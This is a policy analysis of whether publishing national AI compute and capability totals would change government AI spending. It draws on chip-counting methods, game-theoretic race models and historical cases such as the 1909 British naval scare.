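# Effects of disclosing AI compute and capability totals on national investment decisions

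## What AI compute and capability totals are, and how publishing them could change a budget

Compute is the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running modern AI systems. Because compute is physical, expensive and concentrated in a few countries, proposals for international AI agreements often ask states to disclose how much they hold and what their strongest systems can do. A state could make a declaration, which is a disclosure about its own holdings, or join a data exchange, in which governments share figures repeatedly and perhaps in confidence. If states disclose nothing, foreign intelligence services and independent researchers can still produce outside estimates.

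A published total of AI compute or capability might change government investment, meaning public spending, subsidy and procurement, or it might have no effect. The figure might calm a rival that had feared a higher one, alarm a rival that had assumed a lower one, or let an ally spend less. No study appears to have measured the effect for AI, so most of the evidence has to come by analogy from armaments, nuclear stockpiles and supercomputers, where governments set budgets after figures were published. How far these analogies apply depends partly on what an AI total is, and it is a less reliable number than a count of warheads.

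### Counting chips

A compute total is a single figure for the AI compute that a country holds or hosts. Because chips differ enormously, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing power. For each type of chip, they multiply the quantity by the chip's peak speed and divide by the peak speed of an H100, then add up the results. Aqib Zakaria does this for China in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. By Zakaria's count, Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were designed to comply with American export controls, and these equal about 224,000 H100-equivalents.

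The gap persists at national scale. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, they would have about 4 percent of Nvidia's aggregate computing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, relays an estimate that China received 18 percent of the world's AI chips between 2022 and June 2026 but less than 10 percent of the computing power. An official could truthfully quote the first figure to raise alarm or the second to reassure.

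H100-equivalents are also biased, because they record peak arithmetic, which matters most for training, whereas running a trained model for users (inference) depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Zakaria concedes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference, though he counts it as less than a sixth of an H100. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li, of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, applied an index built for inference to the chips sold so far. Capacity grew 4.6-fold on that index, compared with 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit operations, the usual basis for H100-equivalents. A Russian summary of the work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips made up 73 percent of the inference capacity but only 50 percent of the peak compute. It also reports that in a check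 on a real model, Kimi K3, one of those chips delivered about half the throughput that the index implied, so the index is for now less certain than H100-equivalents, though better suited to inference.

Some counts use megawatts instead, because a data centre's power supply is harder to hide than its chips and developers already plan in megawatts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, as running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by December 2025, or more than 200 megawatts. But a megawatt yields much less compute with old chips than with new ones, and power figures for planned sites are easily mixed into totals for working ones. TRG Datacenters, a vendor, may have counted planned sites in its ranking *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which lists the United Arab Emirates at 23.1 million H100-equivalents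 and 6.4 gigawatts. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at a little over 15 million H100-equivalents. The Emirati figure is plausible only if it includes projects such as the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) still described as a plan.

### Whose compute it is

Once the unit is settled, someone has to decide which chips belong to which country. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) separates the supply-chain positions held by a country's companies from those on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions, while Switzerland hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam hosts four. According to the report, neither connection by itself establishes government control, and the same would be true of chips declared as "national" compute.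 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Those chips need not all be in the United States, and the American government commands few of them in any ordinary sense. A count by owner also would not show who uses the chips, since most developers of frontier systems do not own the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

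This matters most for China, where estimates differ on both the total compute and the share rented abroad. Zakaria estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* put rented capacity at two-fifths of China's compute. If that share held for Zakaria's total, about 1.7 million would be on Chinese soil. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates 4.6 million for 2026, of which only about 1 million is rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

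Nick Corvino attacked the same problem from the other end in a companion piece, also titled ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. He estimated the work that China's AI systems do and asked how many chips it would take:

- Inference needs about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips in service are busy perhaps 55 percent of the time, which implies 431,000 installed.
- Training adds a cluster of about 128,000, for a minimum of roughly 558,000.
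- If only a fifth of the whole national fleet is at work at any moment, the rest being in reserve, in transit or not yet online, the total is 2.8 million.

The match with Zakaria's figure is weaker support than it looks, even though the two did not compare notes until both had finished. Corvino considers 10 to 30 percent plausible for the working share of the fleet, and over that range the same workload gives about 1.9 to 5.6 million. He allows that both figures may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

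China's industry ministry publishes a figure too, in yet another unit. It reports 1,882 exaflops, an exaflop being a billion billion calculations a second. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains that the ministry counts the simpler calculations that AI work uses. On the stricter standard of the Top500 list of supercomputers, the same machines would come to between 120 and 230 exaflops. The difference of eight to sixteen times comes from the type of calculation counted, not from dishonesty.

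### Why capability is harder

A capability total is a summary figure for what a country's strongest AI systems can do, such as the best score on an index or the longest task that a system completes reliably. It depends on which tests the compiler picks and how much weight each one gets, whereas a compute total is based on hardware that an inspector could in principle count.

Which AI model ranks first can depend on which abilities an index measures. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's overall index, which combines many tests into one number, with 166 to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. The choice of index hardly matters for a national total here because both companies are American. If they were in rival countries, each government could truthfully announce that it was ahead by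 citing a different index.

Two months later, both numbers were out of date. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test, dated 17 November 2026, of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which by then led the index. Epoch gave the models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A record score therefore does not show that a system can do a job, which is presumably what a defence or finance ministry would want to know.

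A country's AI systems could also improve even if it bought no chips. Egan cites research that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is known as distillation. The Institute for Progress credits distillation with much of China's success in staying close to the United States. By its figures, the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about 6.5 months. An American legislator might feel little urgency after seeing only the compute ratio, but call for an emergency programme after seeing only the lag.

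### Who knows what today

In 2023 the OECD said in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* that no country had data on its national AI compute. In the report's key takeaways, it claimed only that no country had "sufficient" data, which is easier to defend. The complaint was fair, even though one of the three co-chairs of the OECD's expert group on AI compute was a vice president at Nvidia, which stands to gain when governments plan for more compute.

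Since then, outsiders have done most of the public measurement. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, Georgetown University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, presents a dataset of large AI computing clusters with their owners and countries. Epoch has since added databases of chip sales, chip owners and chip imports. Manufacturers mostly don't disclose exact sales, so Epoch infers them from revenue and other evidence, and it labels all its sales figures as estimates, often with significant uncertainty. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's cluster data to chart existing and planned systems, and warned readers to treat the Chinese figures for existing systems as a lower bound. China's ministry publishes a national total, but the United States does not, because private companies own most of the hardware and measure it in different ways. Intelligence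 services may well know more, and Zakaria writes that he hopes they do.

Li published the latest growth figure on 18 November 2026, reporting that the total peak compute of all AI chips sold so far rose 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Emberson had earlier estimated, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so growth in the stock seems to have slowed. Growth in new supply has slowed too. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

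Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported on 27 October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. The American share of new supply seems to be rising. Banyan Hill, again citing Epoch, puts it at 60 to 63 percent a year in 2022–24, 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute below 5 percent in 2025. Most countries have almost none. An Oxford analysis, reported in the Croatian magazine Bug's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, found suitable data centres in only 33 countries, and data centres fit for training advanced models in 24.

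A large national compute total also doesn't mean that a country's leading laboratories can use that compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half.

### From a published figure to a budget

Diplomats tend to expect disclosure to change a rival's budget. A government learns that the other side has more or less than it thought, revises its view of the danger and changes its spending. The effect depends on how far the figure corrects the government's estimate and how much uncertainty it removes. Suppose an American planner accepts Zakaria's estimate for China. If he uses the central figure, he plans against 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If he practises worst-case planning, which sets the budget by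 the highest plausible estimate, he plans against 4.8 million. If the worst-case planner believed a declaration of 2.8 million, his best guess would stay the same, but the figure that determines his budget would fall by 2 million. If he believed a declaration of 5 million, his best guess would rise by 2.2 million, but the budget figure would rise by only 0.2 million. A declaration he did not believe would have no effect, or would make him wonder what it was meant to hide.

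Allies can draw different conclusions from the same figures. A partner that sees overwhelming American compute may decide that it can spend less, which economists call free-riding. Or it may worry about depending on the United States. Egan reports that even close American allies have called for AI compute from outside the United States, partly because they are uneasy about Washington's use of economic tools for security ends. Phillips-Robins and colleagues observe that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. A European finance minister could respond to that comparison by funding more data centres or by giving up on catching up.

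Voters and legislators may react too, and the direction is no more certain. A parliament that learns of its country's low rank might vote money to raise it. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* notes that many candidates in the American elections of November 2026 ran against data centres, and that the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Nothing suggests that a national compute figure drove those campaigns, but they make it plausible that some electorates would respond to a record total by demanding a stop to construction.

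Agencies, companies and think tanks can also cite a rival's total, or their own country's low one, to support a request to the government that they would have made anyway. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use national shares to argue for faster permits and grid connections. The Institute for Progress uses its estimate of China's rented compute to argue for tighter limits on cloud access. These arguments may be good, but a figure used this way will appear in speeches and budget documents whether or not it changed any official's mind.

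### Public money is the smaller part

All of these routes lead to governments, which pay for only a modest part of AI. Understanding AI puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118 percent on a year earlier. Egan puts China's investment through its main state chip fund, one of the largest public efforts anywhere, at close to $100 billion, less than half what the five companies spent in that quarter. The comparison is rough, since the fund backs semiconductors in general over many years and the companies build more than AI facilities. Nobody seems to publish a total for government AI spending worldwide, which makes claims about how that spending responds to disclosure harder to check.

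A government that wants more compute may do better to leave its budget unchanged. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a typical 100-megawatt American data centre and found that a year's delay costs it about $550 million over its life, while losing typical state tax incentives costs it $338 million. They recommend speeding up permits and grid connections and keeping scarce public funds out of a lucrative industry. More money may also not buy many more chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, calls chip production a binding constraint on that year's build-out. If a government is worried about a rival's total rather than its own, export controls are cheaper than more spending. A government could therefore react strongly to published totals without changing its budget.

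### Four tests for the evidence

A budget that grew after a figure came out proves little, because budgets grow for many reasons. Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. Was the figure new to the decision-makers?
2. Did the budget depart from earlier plans?
3. Did the decision-makers cite the figure before they decided, or only afterwards?
4. What else happened at the time?

If an intelligence service had known a rival's total for years, publishing it could hardly have changed what ministers believed about that rival, though it could still have influenced the budget through legislators, voters and lobbyists. AI spending is rising steeply anyway, and almost any new programme will look like a response to something, so the plan in place before publication is a better baseline than last year's budget. A minister who cites a ranking when launching a programme may be giving the real reason for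 it or justifying a decision made for other reasons. Minutes, drafts and budget requests from before the decision are much stronger evidence than the launch speech.

The case that a published total changed a decision often fails because other events could explain the decision. In November 2026 the American Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule that capped the computing power Chinese companies may rent. Estimates of that rented compute were already circulating, so the rule could be read as a response to them, through controls rather than spending. But ChinaTalk reports that the rule came days after the Megaspeed scandal at Nvidia, and that it also covered smuggled chips and Chinese orders at foreign chip factories. The estimates may have shaped the cap on rentals, but the scandal would explain the rule's timing at least as well.

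## What formal models predict when rivals learn each other's strength

Suppose a state spends 10 on AI, plus 0.3 times the strength it believes its rival has. Economists call this kind of rule a reaction function. The state would spend 10 if it had no rival, and the 0.3 measures how strongly it responds to one. Suppose also that the rival's strength is either 60 or 140, with equal probability.

If the rival keeps its total secret, the state plans against the average of 100 and spends 40. If the rival publishes a total that the state believes, the state spends 28 when the total is 60 and 52 when it is 140. Disclosure therefore changes spending in both cases but doesn't change average spending, because the average of 28 and 52 is also 40.

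The same holds for any straight-line rule if the state's beliefs are right on average, because good and bad surprises then cancel out. Anyone who expects published AI totals to generally lower or raise government investment must therefore be relying on something this rule leaves out, such as biased beliefs. If the state thinks the chance of 140 is four in five when it is really one in two, it plans against 124 and spends 47.2, and disclosure lowers its average spending to 40. If it instead thinks the chance is one in five, it plans against 76 and spends 32.8, and disclosure raises the average to 40.

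If a planner prepares for the worst case, credible disclosure can lower his spending but never raise it, even when his beliefs are unbiased. Under secrecy he assumes the rival has 140, the top of the range he thinks possible, and spends 52. A declaration that convinces him the total is between 80 and 120 lowers his spending to 46, but one that proves only that the rival has at least 80 leaves it at 52, because it doesn't lower the top of the range. Counting the chips in a declared data centre proves only a minimum, since the rival may have others it didn't declare.

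The response may also be nonlinear. A state that finds itself far behind might give up and spend only 10, or it might respond more than proportionately to a strong rival, for instance by spending 10 plus 0.003 times the square of the rival's strength.

| How the state responds | Spending under secrecy | Rival reveals 60 | Rival reveals 140 | Average after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, plans on the average | 40 | 28 | 52 | 40 |
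| Straight line, plans on the worst case | 52 | 28 | 52 | 40 |
| Gives up when far behind | 40 | 28 | 10 | 19 |
| Responds more than proportionately | 40 | 20.8 | 68.8 | 44.8 |

The rule a rival follows also affects which states would want to publish. Suppose a state wants its rival to spend little. If the rival follows the straight line, the state should reveal a total of 60 but keep quiet about 140, although the rival may infer a high total from its silence. If the rival gives up when far behind, a strong state should publish its total, and a weak one has a reason to exaggerate. The arithmetic doesn't show which rule governments follow, so theorists have tried to derive the response from what states want.

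### A race in which states choose how careful to be

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states that compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each state starts with a research capability, x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then picks a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. More safety slows the state down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The winner uses the technology, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states.

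Decisiveness, m, sets how strongly a small lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. The odds in the leading state's favour are e^(m × lead) to 1. With a lead of 0.1, it wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. Enmity, η, is how much a state minds losing to its rival. The state values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − η. At an enmity of 0.9, the rival's success is worth only a tenth as much as the state's own, so the state will run a large risk of disaster to prevent it.

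Emery-Xu and colleagues solve this game under different assumptions about what the states know. In the no-information case, neither state knows even its own capability. In the private case, each knows its own but not its rival's. In the public case, each knows both.

The public case is simplest when m is infinite, meaning the better performer always wins. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can draw level only by cutting its safety to s − Δ. Winning at that level would be worth s − Δ to the laggard, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. These are equal when s = Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses s = min(1, Δ/η), which is complete safety when Δ is at least η.

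At an enmity of 0.9, the chance of disaster is 89 percent when the capability gap is 0.1 and 44 percent when it is 0.5. Disclosure is therefore dangerous if it reveals a close race but reassuring if it reveals that one rival is far ahead.

Close races become much less dangerous when winning depends partly on luck. If one of two equally capable states lowers its safety s slightly, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times the reduction, and winning rather than losing is worth ηs to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now wins with a less safe system. The gain and the loss balance at s = 2/(mη). At an enmity η of 0.9, the two states choose safety of 0.74 if m is 3, 0.37 if m is 6 and 0.11 if m is 20.

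In the private case, where each state knows only its own capability, most of the danger comes from weak states. A weak state suspects that it is behind and cuts corners on safety to catch up. It does so even in races it has almost no hope of winning, because it cannot see how far ahead its rival is. If the rival's capability were published, the weak state would see that cutting corners in those races was not worthwhile.

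Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the cases numerically, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. Public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6 and riskier above that. They also proved that the no-information case is always at least as safe as the private one, but a government can hardly avoid knowing its own strength.

### How general the result is

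The model generalises an older one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had assumed that the best performer always wins, which is the same as making m infinite. They concluded that the more AI developers know about their own and each other's capabilities, the greater the danger. Their formulas are less one-sided than that. For two teams and an enmity of 0.9, they give these chances of disaster:

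| Maximum capability, μ | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |
| 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

When μ is higher, differences in capability matter more to the outcome than cutting corners does, so the risk falls in every column. It falls faster in the private case, because a dangerous winner there must have low capability, so its rival's capability must have been low too. In the public case, a dangerous winner only requires the two capabilities to be close. Where μ is small, publishing capabilities reduces the risk slightly, even in a race that the better performer always wins. Armstrong and colleagues noticed something similar for races with low enmity.

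According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, when m is infinite, μ must exceed ((η + 1)³ + η²)/3η for public information to be the riskier of the two. The cube appears to be a mistake for a square. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give (η + 1)², and the resulting condition applies only when μ is at least η + 1. At an enmity of 0.9, the printed condition requires μ to be above 2.84, but the table shows public information as riskier already at 2. The true crossing point is almost exactly 1.44, the value used in the comparison that produced the threshold of 6.

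The slip does not affect the main argument, but the threshold of 6 depends on the values of μ and η, and with different values it would change or disappear. At μ = 1.44, public and private information come out equally dangerous when m is infinite, so publicity adds danger only when decisiveness is high but finite. Nobody has measured any of these parameters for AI, and it is not obvious how to measure them.

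### From safety to spending

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues does not directly predict investment, because it fixes each state's capability in advance and lets the state choose only how much of it to give up for safety. They justify this by arguing that technology races are usually too short for states to increase their military budgets much. Their account of the atomic bomb fits this poorly, since they report that American funding rose drastically as officials became more confident of success, and that spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944. In their conclusion, they suggest a model in which states choose how much to spend and can stay out of the race.

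If a state could buy performance with money instead of gaining it by cutting safety, its incentive to spend might be greatest in a close race and fall for both the leader and the laggard as the gap widened. At m = 6, a small improvement in performance adds about five and a half times as much to the chance of winning when the rivals are level as when one leads by 0.5.

If governments behave like this, the effect of disclosure depends on what they believed beforehand. Two governments that each thought the race was level would both spend less after learning that one was far ahead, while two that had imagined a wide gap would both spend more after learning that they were level. For AI, the effect therefore depends largely on whether they publish compute or capability totals, since by the Institute for Progress's figures the United States leads China by a wide margin in training compute but a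 narrow one in capability.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer in support of their model are inconclusive. On their reading, Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missiles hoping the United States would give up, but it built more missiles instead. That is evidence about weapons spending, which the model holds constant, not safety. They also cite South Africa, which secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without setting off a race. They class this as a case with a small gap between the laggard and a capable leader, but the leaders they have in mind are the two superpowers, and South Africa was far behind both.

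### When states choose what to build and what to hide

In other models, states choose how much to arm and often want to hide their choice, so a state's uncertainty about its rival is partly the rival's deliberate doing. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) begins with two states that have no secrets. Each invests in military capacity, then they bargain, and they go to war if bargaining fails. Across a large class of such models, states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

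The intuition is that a rival who knows exactly how strong a state is need offer it only what that strength can command. A government asked to declare its AI compute might resist for the same reason, even if it had nothing alarming to declare. However, the result concerns the risk of war and doesn't show whether compulsory disclosure would lead states to build more or less.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of Andrew Kydd's work on arms races (2000), states that others consider weak tend to arm in private to get better terms. If so, voluntary declarations would miss the build-ups that rivals least expect.

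In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model a small power that may or may not have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. If its larger opponent can't tell whether it has them, the doubt provides some of the protection that real weapons would, so the small power has less reason to acquire them. On this account, forcing a weak state to reveal its weakness could lead it to arm. The argument applies to AI only if a reputation for having compute protects a country, as a reputation for having nuclear weapons might, and outsiders don't know how much compute the country has. Such uncertainty is harder to maintain when researchers publish estimates of chip sales and data centres.

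Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *Known Unknowns*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a state can make a large military investment that would shift the balance of power, and its adversary can attack to prevent this. If the adversary can see the investment perfectly, the threat of attack deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If investments can go undetected, the state may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result only when it is too late to prevent. Because the adversary knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

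The two accounts conflict because disclosure exposes a state's weakness in Baliga and Sjöström's model, while in Debs and Monteiro's it exposes a build-up early enough for someone to stop it. For AI, it therefore matters whether a rival could act against a build-up it saw coming. A government that depends on imported chips might invest less if revealing its programme would bring export controls. One that makes its own chips has less to fear from disclosure, unless its rival is prepared to sabotage data centres.

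Disclosure can also change a state's view of the prize. *Designing Dynamic Contests* (Kostas Bimpikis, Shayan Ehsani and Mohamed Mostagir, 2019) studies the design of innovation contests. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite it for two opposing effects. Competitors who learn that they are far behind may concede, but even a proof-of-concept demonstration may increase competition, presumably because it shows that the goal is attainable.

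This second effect could be large for AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of the case for racing to superintelligence, points out that the case assumes states are well informed. A state unaware that superintelligence might bring a decisive military advantage would have no motive to race for it. A striking capability total might give that motive even to governments that had never thought of themselves as competitors. A compute total is less likely to have this effect, because a count of chips does not show what the chips make possible.

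### Hidden progress in recent models of AI races

A one-off declaration may matter less than how quickly rivals can detect a change. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI developers that each choose a speed, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a developer at full speed. Whenever the more advanced developer is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both developers' profits. Both could move no faster than safety research, but each would profit from a lead over the other.

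In the basic version, each developer immediately sees what the other has done. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that progress stays hidden until a developer deploys its model, after a fixed lag. A developer that breaks from pacing can race unseen during the lag. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the first developer has a lead that the rival cannot close. A longer lag makes breaking from pacing more tempting.

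Pacing can survive a longer disclosure lag when racing is more dangerous. The following figures use the profit and growth rates from one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations and assume, for simplicity, that the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The units are arbitrary. If the hazard rate (the rate at which disaster arrives) is below 0.5, pacing fails however short the lag. The longest lag it can survive is about 0.09 units of time at a hazard rate of 0.6, about 0.27 at 0.75, and about 0.61 at 0.9. At 1 or above, pacing survives any lag because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Faster disclosure therefore helps only at intermediate hazard rates.

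For governments, this favours frequent data exchanges over occasional declarations. It also suggests that a capability total would be more useful if it included models still inside the laboratory, since a total based on released systems would have the same lag that causes the problem. Even then, disclosure only makes restraint possible. In the model with lags, racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so two developers that each expect the other to race will do so however well informed they are.

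The players in this model are firms, and moving faster has no direct cost for them. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But a government would have to pay to race, which should make restraint somewhat easier to sustain than it is in the model.

The same economists found two months earlier that better monitoring is not always an improvement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers developers that can stop for good but can't slow down and restart. Each learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the delays are long, stopping first is unattractive because the rival will keep advancing for some time before it stops too. In some equilibria, neither developer then ever stops, and disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough, both eventually stop in every equilibrium.

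But suppose each developer also suspects that its rival would never stop. Faster detection then reduces what a developer loses by waiting to see whether the other stops first. When trust is moderate, an improvement in transparency can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a further improvement restores it. If this holds for governments, a partly effective data exchange could leave two moderately distrustful rivals worse off than no exchange. This prediction is fragile because it depends on stopping being irreversible, and a government that freezes its AI budget can unfreeze it the following year.

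In some models, learning a rival's total has little or no effect on a country's investment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, one more unit of capability adds the same amount to a country's security whether the rival is strong or weak. Unless the rival's strength affects the cost of that unit, learning the rival's strength gives the country a better idea of how safe it is but no reason to change its plans. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, by contrast, an extra unit is worth more when the race is close.

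In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing, depending on whether the costs pass certain thresholds. In a model like this, most corrections to a state's estimate of its rival's strength would not change its policy, because they would leave it on the same side of its threshold. An occasional correction would switch it from racing to pausing, or the reverse. A researcher looking for a smooth relation between published totals and budgets could miss this effect.

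Rivals may also be uncertain about each other's intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) presents games in which one state may gain a decisive strategic advantage through powerful AI, and its rival doesn't know whether it would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. An accurate count of chips or a list of test scores would not resolve this uncertainty, and the count could make matters worse if it showed that the advantage was near while the state's intention remained in doubt.

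All of these models also simplify the timing of public investment. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between nations, includes delays between a country identifying a gap in its AI capacity and filling it. Such delays matter because AI is growing quickly. If a rival that declared 100 units today grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate for the world's stock of AI chips, it would hold 676 by the end of a two-year construction programme. A planner who put 100 into his reaction function would build far too little, so a sensible one would respond mainly to his forecast of the rival's growth. A declared total would change his budget to the extent that it changed that forecast.

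## Overestimated rivals: the 1909 naval scare, the bomber gap and the missile gap

Britain in 1909 and the United States in the 1950s raised their arms spending because they expected a rival to have far more weapons than it ended up with. Both governments later received better figures, one of them before it had placed all its orders. These episodes therefore give some evidence of how an accurate total affects a build-up that has already begun.

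### The 1909 naval scare

Dreadnoughts were a new type of battleship that made older ones obsolescent. The British knew in March 1909 that Germany had none in commission, as the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the House of Commons in a speech printed in Hansard (1909), the official record of Parliament. The alarm was about how many Germany would have in two or three years.

German law fixed a timetable for building warships. Based on that timetable, Britain expected Germany to have at most 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, according to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*. In late 1908 the Admiralty learned that German yards were already collecting materials for ships they were not due to start until April 1909. It then forecast that Germany would have 17 by the spring of 1912, and thought 21 possible, when Britain would have 18. Politicians confused matters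 by choosing different dates. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, said that Germany might have 13 by August 1911. The Spectator (1909) reported that Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, calculated that Germany would have 13 by December 1910, against ten British ships.

The evidence was better than critics of the scare later allowed. The naval attaché in Berlin reported that two yards had won contracts months before the usual date. Trevor Dawson, an executive at the arms firm Vickers, went to Danzig to check. The Schichau yard refused to admit him, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a battleship whose contract was not due until April. He also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms together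 used in a year. Vickers stood to profit from a larger British programme, but the German navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, confirmed to the Reichstag at the end of March that his ministry had promised the two contracts early to get a better price.

The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. Its director of intelligence saw no reason why Germany should not complete them in little more than two years, but German yards took 36 to 40 months. As Seligmann explains, British visitors had seen excellent factories and reported on them accurately, but they had not seen the navy's late design changes and inspections, or the slow deliveries of armour from a supplier with a near monopoly. A harmless explanation for the early starts had also reached London before the scare began. The previous attaché maintained that he had told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the yards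 were starting early to avoid dismissing workers in a slump. Ten days after that conversation, Admiral Fisher, the professional head of the navy, wrote to McKenna that the Germans planned an extra ship because their dockyards were short of work.

Germany had ten dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 and did not reach 21 until after the First World War had begun. The official completion date given to the Commons for the two disputed ships was 8 April 1912, three years after the normal contract date (Hansard, 1910).

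Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts in 1908. The government's plan for 1909 provided for four, with power to order four more if German building required it, while the opposition and much of the press demanded all eight at once. In July McKenna announced that the government would build the second four. The next year's navy estimates were £40.6 million, according to Hansard (1910), up from about £35 million in 1909, and McKenna called the total gigantic.

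There is good evidence that the false forecast helped to cause this. McKenna had been a Treasury minister who favoured cutting defence spending, and the prime minister had chosen him partly to restrain the navy, but he changed his position after seeing the intelligence. In January 1909, well before the public outcry, the admirals on the navy's governing board signed a statement vouching for the reported German acceleration and made it known that they would resign if ministers ignored it. Seligmann concludes that the cabinet accepted the larger programme because it accepted the intelligence.

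The correction had much less effect, though it came early. On 29 March, thirteen days after McKenna's forecast, Grey told the Commons that Germany had declared it would not speed up its programme and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. He said he believed the declaration, and McKenna amended his forecast the same day. The government still ordered the extra ships four months later.

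Grey's speech of 29 March, in Hansard, largely explains why. He said the declaration stated an intention, which Germany was free to change. Ships would be ready for trials about six months before they were ready for service, and Germany could use them in an emergency. German factories could stockpile gun turrets without breaking any promise, which would let the yards build faster later. The figure of 13 ships did not show whether the newest would be of a superior type, and it covered nothing after 1912, when ten more might appear in quick succession. Grey said the government would resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national safety. It was planning for the worst case, and the declaration had lowered that estimate for 1910 and 1911 but not for the years that the new British ships were meant to cover.

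Tirpitz had also damaged his own credibility by denying that he had ordered ships ahead of schedule. When the British learned that he had, they disbelieved his statement about completion dates, even though it was true. Fisher told one of the king's secretaries that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". If Germany itself had announced the early contracts and their delivery dates in the autumn of 1908, the same facts might have caused much less alarm.

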